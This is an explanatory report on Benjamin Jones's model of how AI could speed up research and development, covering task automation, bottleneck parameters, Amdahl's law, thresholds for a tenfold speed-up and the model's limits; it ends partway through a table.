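# Bottlenecks in AI-Accelerated Research and Development: Benjamin Jones's Framework and the Prospects for a Large Speed-Up

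## Research tasks, bottlenecks and the question of speed

Through research and development (R&D), universities, firms and governments make discoveries and turn them into products, treatments and better methods of production. Americans today earn about 18 to 20 times as much per person, in real terms, as in 1870, and they live about 35 years longer. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the economist Benjamin F. Jones (2026) attributes these gains mainly to new ways of doing things, such as replacing covered wagons with jets, rather than to more of the old ways.

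Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work, including searching the literature, writing code, building datasets and predicting the shapes of proteins. Jones thinks that if AI speeds up research, this could be its most important economic effect, larger than any effect it has on making goods such as shoes or cars. The likely size of the speed-up is disputed.

Jones holds a chair in entrepreneurship at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management and has long studied how innovation contributes to economic growth. One of his earlier ideas, the "burden of knowledge", is that as human knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master a smaller share of it. He set out his framework for AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from October 2025. The paper is also a chapter of *The Economics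 of Transformative AI*, edited by Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek for the University of Chicago Press. Jones argues that predicting AI's effect on a field of research requires judging three quantities: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

### Computers and productivity

The history of computing gives reason to worry about the remaining tasks. Jones says that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷ over the last five decades. Computers have also spread from a few mainframes to nearly every desk and pocket. Yet by his account, total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital, has only about tripled in that time.

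Both numbers are rough. A rise of 10¹⁷ in fifty years would mean a doubling every ten or eleven months. Moore's law usually refers to a doubling every two years, which would give a factor of about 30 million over the same period. Another economist, Charles I. Jones, poses the same puzzle in *AI and Our Economic Future* with a figure closer to 30 million. He notes that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive.

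The tripling looks too high as well. In FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for United States*, a series from the Penn World Table, the index rose from 0.782 in 1973 to 0.993 in 2023, or about 27 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts growth in private business outside farming at 0.9 percent a year from 1987 to 2025, which would compound to a factor of about 1.6 over fifty years. Output per hour worked grew faster, at 2.0 percent a year, which would compound to a factor of about 2.7, so Jones's tripling fits that measure better than the one he names. The puzzle remains on any of these figures, because computing improved by a factor of tens of millions at the very least, while productivity improved by a factor between 1.3 and 3.

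The usual explanation is what economists call Baumol's cost disease. When an industry becomes very good at making something, the price falls, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and further improvement matters less to the economy as a whole. A combine harvester brings in enormous quantities of corn in a day, and corn is cheap. A restaurant meal takes about as many cooks and waiters as it did fifty years ago, and people spend far more on meals out than on computers. Average productivity comes to depend mostly on activities like restaurant service, which are valuable and hard to improve.

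Jones suspects that research behaves in the same way. Analysing data is a large part of economists' work, and statistical software can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, while the same matrix calculations would take a lifetime by hand. Jones doubts that economics began to advance ten times faster when the software arrived, though he concedes that it is hard to know what one would measure. The problems may also have become harder as the tools improved, in which case the software contributed more than the record suggests. The example therefore makes strong bottlenecks plausible but does not establish that they exist.

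AI may also not repeat the history of the computer. A telescope or a statistics package does one kind of task, while an AI system that can read, plan, write code and criticise a draft does several. The more of a project AI can do, the less remains to slow the project down. The speed-up therefore depends a good deal on which tasks make up a research project.

### A research project as a list of tasks

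Jones describes research as a set of tasks, and one of his examples is an economics project that uses US government records. The economist thinks of a question and a way to answer it with data. She writes a proposal and waits for the Census Bureau to approve it. She gets access to a Research Data Center, where she can work with the records, and learns how the databases fit together and what each variable means. She writes code for the statistical analysis, examines the results, tests whether they hold under different assumptions, and repeats these steps many times. Before she can publish, she has to put her results through a disclosure process.

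An AI system that writes statistical code well speeds up one group of tasks on this list. A better system might also suggest questions, read the data dictionaries and propose tests the economist had not thought of. It would not shorten the wait for approval unless the Census Bureau changed its procedures, so an institution's rules can be a bottleneck just as a technical limit can.

Broader goals require more research tasks. If the goal is to know a protein's shape, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, comes close to doing the entire job. If the goal is a drug for a particular cancer, researchers must also work out what the protein does in the cell, find a compound that disrupts it with tolerable side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. If the goal is a longer human life, developing that drug is one task among many. People who disagree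 about whether AI has "transformed" a field sometimes have goals of different breadth in mind.

Having ideas is also on the list of tasks, and AI may have a real advantage over people here. In his talk, Jones compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors and deciding which to open. A human expert knows only one stretch of the corridor, while a language model was trained on text about all of it. By his account, GNoME, a DeepMind system for discovering materials, has proposed ten times as many new stable materials as researchers already knew. Someone still has to make a material and test whether it is useful.

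### Three ways to average

Averages offer a simple way to see how much a gain on some tasks raises the productivity of a whole project. Suppose a project has two tasks of equal weight, each with a productivity of 1. The project's productivity is then 1, whichever type of average is used. Now suppose AI raises the productivity of one task to some larger number x and leaves the other unchanged.

The arithmetic mean of 1 and x is half their sum, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product. The harmonic mean is found by averaging their reciprocals, 1 and 1/x, and taking the reciprocal of the result, which gives 2/(1 + 1/x).

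| Productivity of the improved task (x) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 | 1,000 | 1.999998 |
| Infinity | no limit | no limit | 2 |

The arithmetic and geometric means grow without bound, though the geometric mean grows much more slowly. The harmonic mean approaches a limit of 2, because 1/x shrinks to zero and leaves 2/1. Raising x from 1 to 10 adds 0.82 to the harmonic mean, and raising it from 10 to infinity adds only another 0.18. But if the neglected task's productivity rises from 1 to 2 while the other's stays infinite, the harmonic mean doubles from 2 to 4.

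The arithmetic mean suits a mathematics exam, where a student who gets 98 percent of the answers right gets 98 percent of the marks. But a rocket with 98 percent of its parts working may well not fly. The geometric and harmonic means describe the rocket better, because a single zero brings either of them to zero. If one component improves without limit, the geometric mean also grows without limit, while the other components cap the harmonic mean. Jones, who writes that "bottlenecks kill infinities", applies the harmonic mean to cancer research. If half the tasks became perfect, instantaneous and free while the other half stayed the same, progress would double.

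Based on empirical estimates he made with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, Jones thinks real research typically combines its tasks in this way.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which Jones identifies as a weighted harmonic mean. If a job takes one unit of time and a fraction f of it is sped up by a factor of s, that part now takes f/s and the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f + f/s), which approaches 1/(1 − f) as s grows without limit. When f is one half, the limit is 2, as in the table.

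Suppose, for illustration, that the census project takes 20 months and that writing code and running the analysis take 8 of them, so f is 0.4. An AI that did this part instantly would cut the project to 12 months, a speed-up of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. A more capable AI couldn't shorten the project further unless it also did other tasks.

The ceiling on speed-up under Amdahl's law rises steeply as f approaches 1, from 10 when f is 0.9 to 100 when f is 0.99. Someone who expects AI to take over nearly every task can therefore accept the law and still expect an enormous acceleration, provided that AI takes over the last few percent of tasks too.

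The simple version also assumes a fixed list of tasks and a fixed division of effort, but a research team would change both. Good predictions might let a laboratory run three experiments instead of ten, which would shorten the slow part of the work. Money that a team no longer spends on programmers can go to whatever is now slowing the work. Jones's model allows for this shift in spending, so its ceilings are higher than Amdahl's for the same share of spending. New tools can also reduce the speed-up by creating new tasks for people, a point that Jones credits to the economist Bronwyn Hall. Checking an AI system's output is a likely example.

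### Faster per dollar, per researcher or per year

"Faster research" can mean at least three things, and the census project shows how much they can differ. Suppose 10 of its 20 months are the economist's own work and 10 are waiting, which she fills with other projects, as most academics would. The AI takes on work that would have taken her 8 of those 10 working months.

Each project now takes her 2 months of effort instead of 10, so progress per researcher rises fivefold. If her salary was the only expense before, and the AI bill for one project equals 2 months of that salary, the cost per project falls from 10 months' pay to 4, and progress per dollar rises 2.5-fold. The speed-up for an individual project is still about 1.67 times.

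Progress per calendar year also depends on whether the projects have to wait for one another. If each new question arises from the answer to the last, discoveries come only 1.67 times faster. If the projects are independent, and the Census Bureau can handle five times as many proposals, her results per year could rise fivefold. Spending also affects annual progress, since a company that doubles its research budget may get twice as much progress in a year with no gain per dollar.

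Jones calculates progress per dollar of R&D spending, at given wages and machine prices. A report that a firm's engineers each produce five times as much code measures output per worker instead, so it and a different multiple from Jones can both be correct.

### Two expectations

Some people expect AI to take over enough research tasks to raise the rate of discovery severalfold or more. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI researchers working in parallel at many times human speed.

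The opposing view is that the tasks AI cannot do, or is not allowed to do, will keep progress near its old pace, however capable AI becomes at the rest.

Few economists hold either view in its pure form. Charles I. Jones considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make economies grow faster, but he also expects bottlenecks, which he calls "weak links", to slow the acceleration. Benjamin Jones puts more weight on bottlenecks. He expects AI to speed research up, but doubts that it will do so tenfold across the board. His main exception is work that already happens entirely on a computer, such as designing algorithms, where he thinks AI may have its biggest effects.

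## Jones's model of AI in research

Jones models a laboratory, firm or public institute that wants to make as much progress as it can on a fixed research budget. It can spend the money on researchers or machines, at prices it cannot influence. He works out the best way to divide the budget, then calculates how much faster research goes when the machines improve.

The closest forerunner of this model is *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Jones and Liu, 2024), which covers the whole economy. In that paper, machines can improve by taking over more tasks and by becoming more productive at the tasks they do. The research model includes both kinds of improvement, and they have very different effects.

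### From tasks to progress

Let Z be the outcome that the research aims to improve, such as the survival of patients with a heart condition or the productivity of a factory. Economists write the speed at which Z rises as Ż, with a dot. The idea production function, which turns research inputs into that speed, is

Ż = ζ Z^φ × [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

Jones labels each task with the letter j and spreads the tasks along a line from 0 to 1, so a stretch of length 0.3 holds 30 percent of them. The team completes an amount r(j) of task j. The integral sign ∫ sums over all the tasks and, together with the two exponents, forms an average of the task outputs. The constant ζ (zeta) converts research into units of the outcome. The exponent φ (phi) determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, which matters only in the long run.

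The bottleneck parameter θ (theta) sets the type of average: arithmetic at 1, geometric at 0 and harmonic at −1. (Jones calls it rho in his talk, but this report uses rho for something else below.) The model requires θ to be below zero. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more, and at minus infinity only the weakest task counts. Economists more often use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), which is 0.5 when θ is −1. Most of the worked examples use a θ of −1, which is roughly what Jones and Ahmadpoor estimated for the typical field.

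### Who does each task

In the model, people can do every task, but machines can do only a share γ (gamma), called the automation share. "Machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. When people do task j, output is H × l(j), where l(j) is the researchers' time spent on it and H is a researcher's output per unit of time. When machines do the task, output is m(j) × x(j), where x(j) is machine time and m(j) is the machine's productivity at that task. To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes people are equally productive at every task, but he allows machines to be much better at some tasks than at others.

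A laboratory uses a machine only where it is cheaper per unit of output. If a researcher's time costs w and machine time costs μ, a unit of the task costs w/H when a person does it and μ/m(j) when a machine does. The machine's cost advantage is the first cost divided by the second, m(j)w/(Hμ), and must be at least 1.

Suppose a researcher who costs $60 an hour can clean two datasets an hour, at $30 each. A machine that costs $6 an hour and takes two hours per dataset does the same job for $12. The machine is four times slower, but the researcher costs 2.5 times as much per dataset. If the machine's price rose above $15 an hour, the laboratory would go back to using the researcher. In this model, a machine can be "productive" because it is very capable or just because it is very cheap, and the results are the same either way.

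Machine productivity therefore varies from task to task, and Jones condenses the whole list into one number, M:

M = [(1/γ) ∫ m(j)^(θ/(1−θ)) dj]^((1−θ)/θ)

The integral covers only the machine tasks. When θ is −1, the inner exponent is −1/2, so M comes from averaging 1/√m over those tasks, inverting the result and squaring it. If a machine has a productivity of 1 at half its tasks and 100 at the other half, the values of 1/√m are 1 and 0.1, which average 0.55. M is then about 3.3, whereas the arithmetic mean of the productivities is 50.5. An AI system that is brilliant at some tasks and ordinary at others therefore has a fairly ordinary M.

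The harmonic mean of 1 and 100 is even lower, about 2. M is higher than this mean because the laboratory can buy extra machine time for the tasks where its machines are weak. Jones defines the overall cost advantage of machines as C = Mw/(Hμ).

### Dividing the budget

The budget D pays for machine time and researchers' time. The laboratory should move money to tasks where another dollar would bring more progress, until the last dollar brings the same progress on every task. When θ is −1, this rule makes the output of each task proportional to one over the square root of its unit cost, and spending on the task proportional to the square root of that cost. If one task becomes 100 times cheaper, the laboratory does ten times as much of it and spends a tenth as much on it, relative to the other tasks.

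A hypothetical laboratory can illustrate all the main results. It has a budget of $300,000 a month. People do half the tasks and machines do the other half. Doing all the human tasks once costs $2,000, and doing all the machine tasks once costs $500, so machines have a cost advantage of 4.

Following the rule, the laboratory does twice as many rounds of the machine tasks as of the human tasks. It spends $100,000 on 200 machine rounds and $200,000 on 100 human rounds. Its research output is the harmonic mean of 100 and 200, which is about 133. Splitting the money equally would buy 75 human rounds and 300 machine rounds, for an output of 120.

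Machines do half the tasks here but receive a third of the money. That third is the non-labour share, s_X, and Jones derives it as

s_X = 1 / [1 + ((1 − γ)/γ) C^b], where b = θ/(θ − 1)

The exponent b, a shorthand used in every later formula, equals 1/2 when θ is −1. The non-labour share cannot exceed γ, and it falls as machines improve. Jones usually sets this share at one third, because labour accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending in US and OECD statistics.

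### The rate of progress

Putting the best division of the budget back into the idea production function gives the central result of the paper, its equation 8:

Ż/Z = ζ Z^(φ−1) D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b)

The left side of the equation is the growth rate of the outcome. On the right, the long expression in the denominator is the cost of one unit of finished research, an average of the costs of machine tasks (μ/M) and human tasks (w/H), weighted by the number of each. The example laboratory gets 133 units for $300,000, so a unit costs $2,250. Doubling the budget doubles progress, as long as wages and machine prices stay the same.

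If AI suddenly improves, the numerator stays the same at first, so the immediate speed-up per dollar is the old cost of a unit of research divided by the new cost. Jones's other results are special cases of this ratio.

### Better machines on the same tasks

Amodei has proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps. For small improvements, Jones's model implies that a 1 percent rise in M raises progress by s_X percent, or about a third of a percent. Machines that are 1 percent better do the same work for about 1 percent less, which saves 1 percent of the third of the budget spent on them.

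Larger improvements bring less than this rule suggests. As machines improve, the laboratory spends a smaller share of its money on them, so the next improvement saves less. If M rises by a multiple λ (lambda), progress rises by a multiple of

[1 − (1 − λ^(−b)) s_X]^(−1/b)

The table applies the formula with θ at −1, a starting non-labour share of one third and machines doing half the tasks.

| Rise in machine productivity (λ) | Speed-up per dollar | Non-labour share afterwards |
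|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.23 | 26% |
| 10 times | 1.68 | 14% |
| 100 times | 2.04 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.25 | 0.05% |
| Infinite | 2.25 | 0% |

Perfect, costless machines would therefore multiply the rate of progress by 2.25, the limit given by (1 − s_X)^(−1/b) = (2/3)^(−2).

Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 1.5 if a third of the work became instantaneous. Suppose the machines in the example laboratory become infinitely productive while its spending stays the same. The laboratory still does 100 rounds of the human tasks, and the harmonic mean of 100 and infinity is 200, so its output rises from 133 to 200, a factor of 1.5. But it no longer needs the $100,000 it was spending on machines. If it hires researchers with that money, it does 150 rounds of the human tasks and its output rises to 300, a further factor of 1.5 and a total of 2.25.

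The ceiling depends heavily on θ. The exponent 1/b equals 1 + 1/|θ|, so with a non-labour share of one third, the ceiling is 1.5^(1 + 1/|θ|).

| Bottleneck parameter (θ) | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up with infinite M |
|---|---|---|
| −1/4 | 0.80 | 7.6 |
| −1/2 | 0.67 | 3.4 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| Falling without bound | 0 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. Better machines then add nothing by themselves, and the whole gain of 1.5 comes from spending the machine budget on people instead. As θ approaches zero from below, the ceiling rises without limit. Economists often set θ to exactly zero, which gives the Cobb-Douglas form. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) builds its growth model on this form, in which perfect machines would make research infinitely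 fast.

One third is also a generous estimate of what AI could improve. Jones points out that much non-labour spending goes on buildings and materials, and that research machines include particle accelerators and devices that copy DNA. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, the ceiling falls to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

The ceiling could be lower still in a university laboratory. Drawing on a National Science Foundation survey, Besiroglu and colleagues put capital equipment at about 6 percent of academic research spending in science and engineering in 2020, with 14 percent in chemistry and 15 percent in physics. Jones's formula then gives ceilings of 1.13 at 6 percent and 1.38 at 15 percent, even if AI perfected every piece of equipment. A single value of s_X for all research would miss a lot of variation, however. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that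 research using deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, is about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research in general.

### More tasks for the machines

So far the machines have kept to their old tasks. In his talk Jones describes automation as something that "leverages scarce labor", because researchers who have fewer tasks to do can get more of each one done. He writes ρ (rho) for the remaining human share, the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. If M stays the same, the speed-up is

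[ρ + (1 − ρ) s_X/γ]^(−1/b)

When machines do every task, ρ is zero and the speed-up is (γ/s_X)^(1/b). With machines starting at half the tasks and a third of the spending, that is (3/2)², or 2.25 again. The example laboratory could do every task at machine cost, and its $300,000 would buy 300 rounds of the whole list. This speed-up matches the ceiling for infinitely good machines only because of the starting numbers. If machines had begun with 60 percent of the tasks and a third of the spending, full automation would give 3.24, while the ceiling for infinite M would still be 2.25.

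Full automation brings only a limited gain in this example because M is held fixed. Machines do research work at a quarter of the human cost, which limits how much giving them the remaining tasks can save. Where machines are barely worth using, even complete automation brings no gain. Jones also assumes that machines will have the same average advantage at the new tasks as at the old ones. That may be too optimistic if laboratories automate the most suitable tasks first, or too pessimistic if the AI that takes over the last tasks is much better than today's machines.

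### Both at once

The large numbers appear when machines take over more tasks and also become much better. The general formula, which contains the earlier ones as special cases, is

[λ^(−b) × ((1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ) × s_X + ρ(1 − s_X)]^(−1/b)

The first term inside the brackets is the cost of the machine tasks, and the second is the cost of the tasks people still do, both relative to the original cost of research. As λ grows without limit, the first term vanishes and leaves [ρ(1 − s_X)]^(−1/b), which is 2.25/ρ² when θ is −1. If AI is infinitely good at every task it does, taking over a quarter of human tasks raises progress by a factor of 4, and taking over 90 percent of them raises it by a factor of 225.

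Automation has this squared effect because it raises output in two ways. In the example laboratory, perfect machines free the whole $300,000 for people. If people also do only three quarters of their old tasks, the same money buys 200 rounds of those tasks instead of 150, a gain of a third. The slow tasks also make up a smaller part of the average, which raises output by another third, from 400 to 533, or 4 times the original 133.

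At θ = −1, the ceiling on the speed-up is 1 divided by the square of the share of today's research spending that goes to tasks AI will neither improve nor take over. A share of five sixths gives a ceiling of 1.44, two thirds gives 2.25, one half gives 4 and one fifteenth gives 225. Amdahl's law uses the same formula without squaring the share.

### The threshold for a tenfold speed-up

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that raises the rate of progress tenfold. He takes the number from a suggestion by the editors of the volume containing his paper and from the Industrial Revolution, after which economies grew about 10 to 20 times faster than before 1700.

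AI of any intelligence level cannot speed up research tenfold unless it takes over enough human tasks, which Jones puts at approximately half. At exactly half, the formula gives a ceiling of 9, and the ceiling passes 10 once AI does about 53 percent. The table uses the same starting values as before: θ is −1, non-labour inputs account for a third of spending, and machines already do half of all tasks.

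| Human tasks that machines take over | Ceiling with infinite M | Rise in M needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | Impossible |
| 25% | 4 | Impossible |
| 50% | 9 | Impossible |
| 60% | 14 | 116 times |
| 80% | 56 | 11 times |
| 90% | 225 | 6.4 times |
| 100% | None | 4.4 times |

Just above the threshold, a little more automation greatly reduces the intelligence needed. Raising the automated share of tasks from 50 to 60 percent lowers the required rise in M from infinity to about a hundredfold, and raising it to 80 percent lowers it to about tenfold. Automating further still helps a laboratory, but less. Jones concludes that a tenfold speed-up needs substantial but not complete automation of human research tasks. Amodei's millions of geniuses would not produce a tenfold speed-up if people still had to do more than about half of their present tasks.

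The threshold is lower when bottlenecks are weaker. At θ = −1/2, the same formula gives 10 once AI has taken over about 30 percent of human tasks and become infinitely good at them.

The speed-up has no ceiling in the last row of the table, where no human task remains. It equals 2.25 times λ, so progress rises in proportion to M. A machine workforce a thousand times more productive does research 2,250 times faster per dollar. If people kept even 1 percent of their tasks, the speed-up could not exceed 22,500.

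M, however, covers every machine in the laboratory, including centrifuges and telescopes that would stay the same even if an infinitely capable AI replaced all the researchers. Suppose those instruments account for half of the non-labour spending, or a sixth of the whole budget. By the squaring rule, even an infinitely capable AI that took over every human task could then bring at most a 36-fold speed-up. The share of human tasks that AI must take over for a tenfold speed-up would rise from 53 percent to about 78 percent. Jones notes that such instruments make his largest multiples harder to reach, and he thinks a superintelligence might bring only a modest acceleration in drug development and particle physics.

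### Short-run and long-run gains

All these multiples describe the moment after AI improves, before the outcome Z has had time to change. If φ is negative, each advance then makes the next one harder, and the absolute speed Ż falls back from its new level. If φ is positive, advances open up new possibilities, and Ż keeps rising.

For outcomes that people track by their growth rate, such as income per person or the number of transistors on a chip, the threshold is φ = 1, because equation 8 contains Z to the power φ − 1. When φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as Z rises unless research effort keeps growing. Jones cites evidence from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that φ is below 1 for both the whole economy and Moore's law, so he expects a jump in AI's abilities to have larger effects at first than in the long run.

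The lasting effects could be much smaller. Suppose φ is −1 and research effort grows by a constant 4 percent a year. The outcome's growth rate settles at effort growth divided by 1 − φ, which is 2 percent a year. If a one-time advance in AI then makes research permanently 2.25 times as productive, growth jumps to 4.5 percent. But each year's advances make later ones harder, so growth falls to 2.8 percent after about 17 years and eventually returns to 2 percent. The outcome ends up 1.5 times as high as it would have been without AI, a lead of about twenty years at the old pace. A permanently higher growth rate would require AI to keep improving, or research effort to grow faster.

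Jones argues that AI could be enormously important without being transformative, and he calls speed-ups of perhaps 1.2 or 1.5 times "economically meaningful AI". If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, he writes, living standards would multiply about 50 times over the next 150 years, the equivalent of three Industrial Revolutions. That is a speed-up of 1.44, the same as his ceiling for AI that perfects half of the non-labour tasks. But if φ is below 1, a single speed-up of that size would not keep growth at 2.6 percent for 150 years. With φ at −1, it would leave productivity only 20 percent higher in the long run than it would otherwise have been. Reaching the 50-fold gain would take a long series of such improvements.

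### What the model leaves out

Jones assumes that a laboratory can always hire more researchers at the going wage, noting that R&D is only about 3 percent of the economy. The assumption is safe for one laboratory, but if every laboratory in a field spends its savings on the same few specialists, their pay may rise faster than their number. In the extreme case where the number of researchers cannot rise at all, the second step disappears and the ceiling with perfect machines falls from 2.25 to 1.5. The tenfold threshold then rises from 53 to 61 percent of human tasks.

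Computing power can also run short. In Jones's model, a company can buy more chips at a constant price, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies an AI company with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of computing power for running AI workers. Tasks combine in the same way as in Jones's model, but a company that automates more of them has to spread the same computing power over them all. If its computers can supply as much research labour as its human staff, automating more than half of the tasks brings no further gain until the AI gets more work out of each chip.

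Tadepalli also allows for duplicated effort. When many researchers work in parallel, some find the same thing, so doubling the research may produce less than twice the progress. Jones's equation leaves out this loss because it makes progress proportional to the budget. The loss might matter most for a laboratory that runs a million copies of the same AI system.

The model counts waiting only if it costs money, so it would leave out the ten months of waiting in the census project. AI companies also have to wait during long training runs, the weeks or months in which computers fit a new AI system to its data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists these runs among the things that could limit the rate of progress even if each generation of AI were a bigger advance than the last.

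Jones also takes improvements in AI as given. He asks what happens if M rises a hundredfold or people keep a fifth of their tasks, without specifying how AI would get there. When the research is itself about AI, faster progress could raise M and lower ρ, speeding up progress further. Tadepalli includes this feedback loop in his model by letting both the range of tasks AI can do and its output per chip rise with the state of AI technology. Such a loop could take a laboratory past Jones's threshold sooner, but it would not change the threshold itself.

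Within a single task, output is m(j) × x(j), so a laboratory can replace one excellent AI system with enough copies of a poor one. Tadepalli objects to a similar feature of older growth models, in which enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Jones's model avoids that conclusion across tasks, since machines cannot do tasks outside their share however much a laboratory spends, but the conclusion still holds for tasks within that share. If a problem needs one very good idea, the model will overstate the value of large numbers of cheap, mediocre machines.

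Finally, the model's list of tasks never changes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and combining distant ideas, points to research on automation in which new tasks for people appear as machines take over old ones. Jones cites Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the work. New human tasks would offset some of the fall in ρ. If AI took over half of the human tasks in a field, but checking and directing its work brought the remaining human share back up from 50 to 70 percent, the ceiling with infinitely good machines would fall from 9 to about 4.6.

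## Estimating how strong the bottlenecks are and how many tasks AI can do

A forecast from Jones's model depends heavily on θ. The table shows what share of today's human research tasks an infinitely capable AI would have to take over to make a tenfold speed-up possible. Non-labour inputs again start at a third of spending.

| Bottleneck parameter (θ) | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Human tasks AI must take over |
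|---|---|---|
| −1/4 | 0.80 | 5% |
| −1/2 | 0.67 | 30% |
| −1 | 0.50 | 53% |
| −2 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Falling without bound | 0 | 85% |

If θ were above about −0.21, perfect machines could bring a tenfold speed-up without taking over any more tasks. Every row of the table describes research with bottlenecks, meaning θ is below zero, so evidence that θ is negative does little to narrow the range of possible speed-ups. A useful estimate has to be precise enough to distinguish −1 from −1/4.

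### Teams of scientists and inventors

The value of −1 comes from research on teamwork. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, used 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents to study how the citation impact of a team's work depends on its members. Most people in the data worked with changing sets of collaborators, so Ahmadpoor and Jones could calculate an index of each person's citation impact by following them across teams. They then treated a team's impact as a generalized mean of its members' indices, adjusted for team size, and looked for the type of mean that fitted the data best.

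Only teams whose members have different indexes provide information about θ, since every type of mean gives the same answer for a team of equals. Suppose one scientist has an index of 10 and another has an index of 40. The arithmetic mean is 25, the geometric mean is 20 and the harmonic mean is 16. If their joint papers do about as well as papers by two scientists who both have an index of 25, the stronger partner is making up for the weaker one. If their joint papers do only as well as papers by two scientists at 16, the weaker partner is holding the team back, and θ is −1.

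Ahmadpoor and Jones found that teams outperform people working alone, but that the advantage shrinks as the gap in citation impact between members grows. A team's less-cited members predict its impact better than its more-cited members. Jones reports that they analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found θ below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1.

The consistency across fields makes a θ above zero hard to defend for teamwork. The exact number is less certain, because nobody assigned researchers to teams at random. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that researchers tend to work with others of similar impact, so the mixed teams used to estimate θ are unusual. A famous professor who writes a paper with a little-known student may have chosen a modest topic for the student's training, or may have spent only a few afternoons on it. The paper would then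 get few citations for reasons largely unrelated to the student's ability, and the estimate of θ would be too low.

### From people to machines

Jones acknowledges in a footnote that this research varied the people on a team, whereas his model varies what machines can do. He argues that the same analytic principles apply. They do, because one can estimate θ from any variation in the inputs, but a value estimated from changes in teams may not hold for changes in machines.

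One difficulty is that team members do not always correspond to separate tasks. If a chemist makes the compounds and a biologist tests them, the way their abilities combine reveals something about how the two tasks combine. But if two coauthors share every task, their results only show how well a strong researcher and a weak one work together. Citation data do not record who did what, so they cannot be used on their own to distinguish these cases.

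A second difficulty is that θ in Jones's model applies to the amount of each task that a laboratory completes, which depends on time as well as ability. If the chemist and the biologist always spend equal time on a project, their abilities can stand in for the amounts, and a harmonic mean of abilities implies a θ of −1. But a sensible team would give more time to the slower task. Abilities would then combine with an exponent of θ/(1 − θ), the same one that appears in the formula for M. For a θ of −1 this exponent is −1/2, which gives an average between the geometric and the harmonic mean. Abilities would approach a harmonic mean only as θ fell without bound. The same citation data could therefore support a ceiling for perfect machines of 2.25 if teams split their time equally, or of only 1.5 if they can move it freely.

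Jones also offers Amdahl's law as a case where θ is −1, and the same problem arises there. The law does give a harmonic mean of speeds, but it describes a computer that can move on to the next part of a job as soon as it finishes one, and that must complete all the parts in fixed proportions. In Jones's model, this corresponds to θ approaching minus infinity. This is why Amdahl's law gave a ceiling of 1.5 for the example laboratory, while a θ of −1 gave 2.25. The law is good evidence that some jobs have severe bottlenecks, but not that θ is −1.

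The estimate may also overstate the bottlenecks, because it is drawn from differences in researchers' ability. A researcher with a low citation index may do a task badly, and one bad analysis can ruin a paper. In a heavily automated laboratory, the remaining people would presumably do their tasks as well as they do now, but too slowly to keep up with the machines. A shortage of good experiments might do less damage than a supply of poor ones.

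These problems bias the estimate in different directions, by unknown amounts. The teamwork estimate is a reasonable starting point for θ, but it is too uncertain to support a result as specific as the 53 percent threshold.

### Projects that fail because of one mistake

When a field has no direct estimate, Jones suggests asking how sensitive its outcomes are to mistakes. Citing the economist Michael Kremer, he notes that in many kinds of work, failing at one critical task makes the whole effort fail. Besides the rocket, his examples in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the transcript of his talk, include a patient with one failed organ and several healthy ones.

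As Jones says, such cases imply only that θ is zero or below, which rules out the arithmetic mean. The geometric and harmonic means both fit these cases, but only the harmonic mean puts a ceiling on the speed-up from better machines. The cases therefore leave open nearly everything that optimists and pessimists disagree about.

It also concerns the complete absence of a task, when the practical question is usually how much of the task a project needs. A company can't sell a drug it has never tested for toxicity, but with very good predictions it might manage with a tenth of the usual tests. Jones's formula uses the same θ for both situations. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but a small amount of a task could be indispensable and the rest fairly easy to cut.

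### Research tools that became vastly better

A second test is whether progress exploded when some important research task became vastly easier. If it did not, Jones argues, θ is low and probably close to −1. He thinks statistical software brought no such explosion in economics.

His model offers a way to judge how informative this evidence is. In his regression example, a computer does in one minute what would take a person a 40-year working lifetime, or about five million working minutes. Suppose that calculation took up 20 percent of spending on empirical economics before computers (an illustrative figure), and then became five million times cheaper while other tasks stayed the same.

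| Bottleneck parameter (θ) | Predicted speed-up in economics |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22 |
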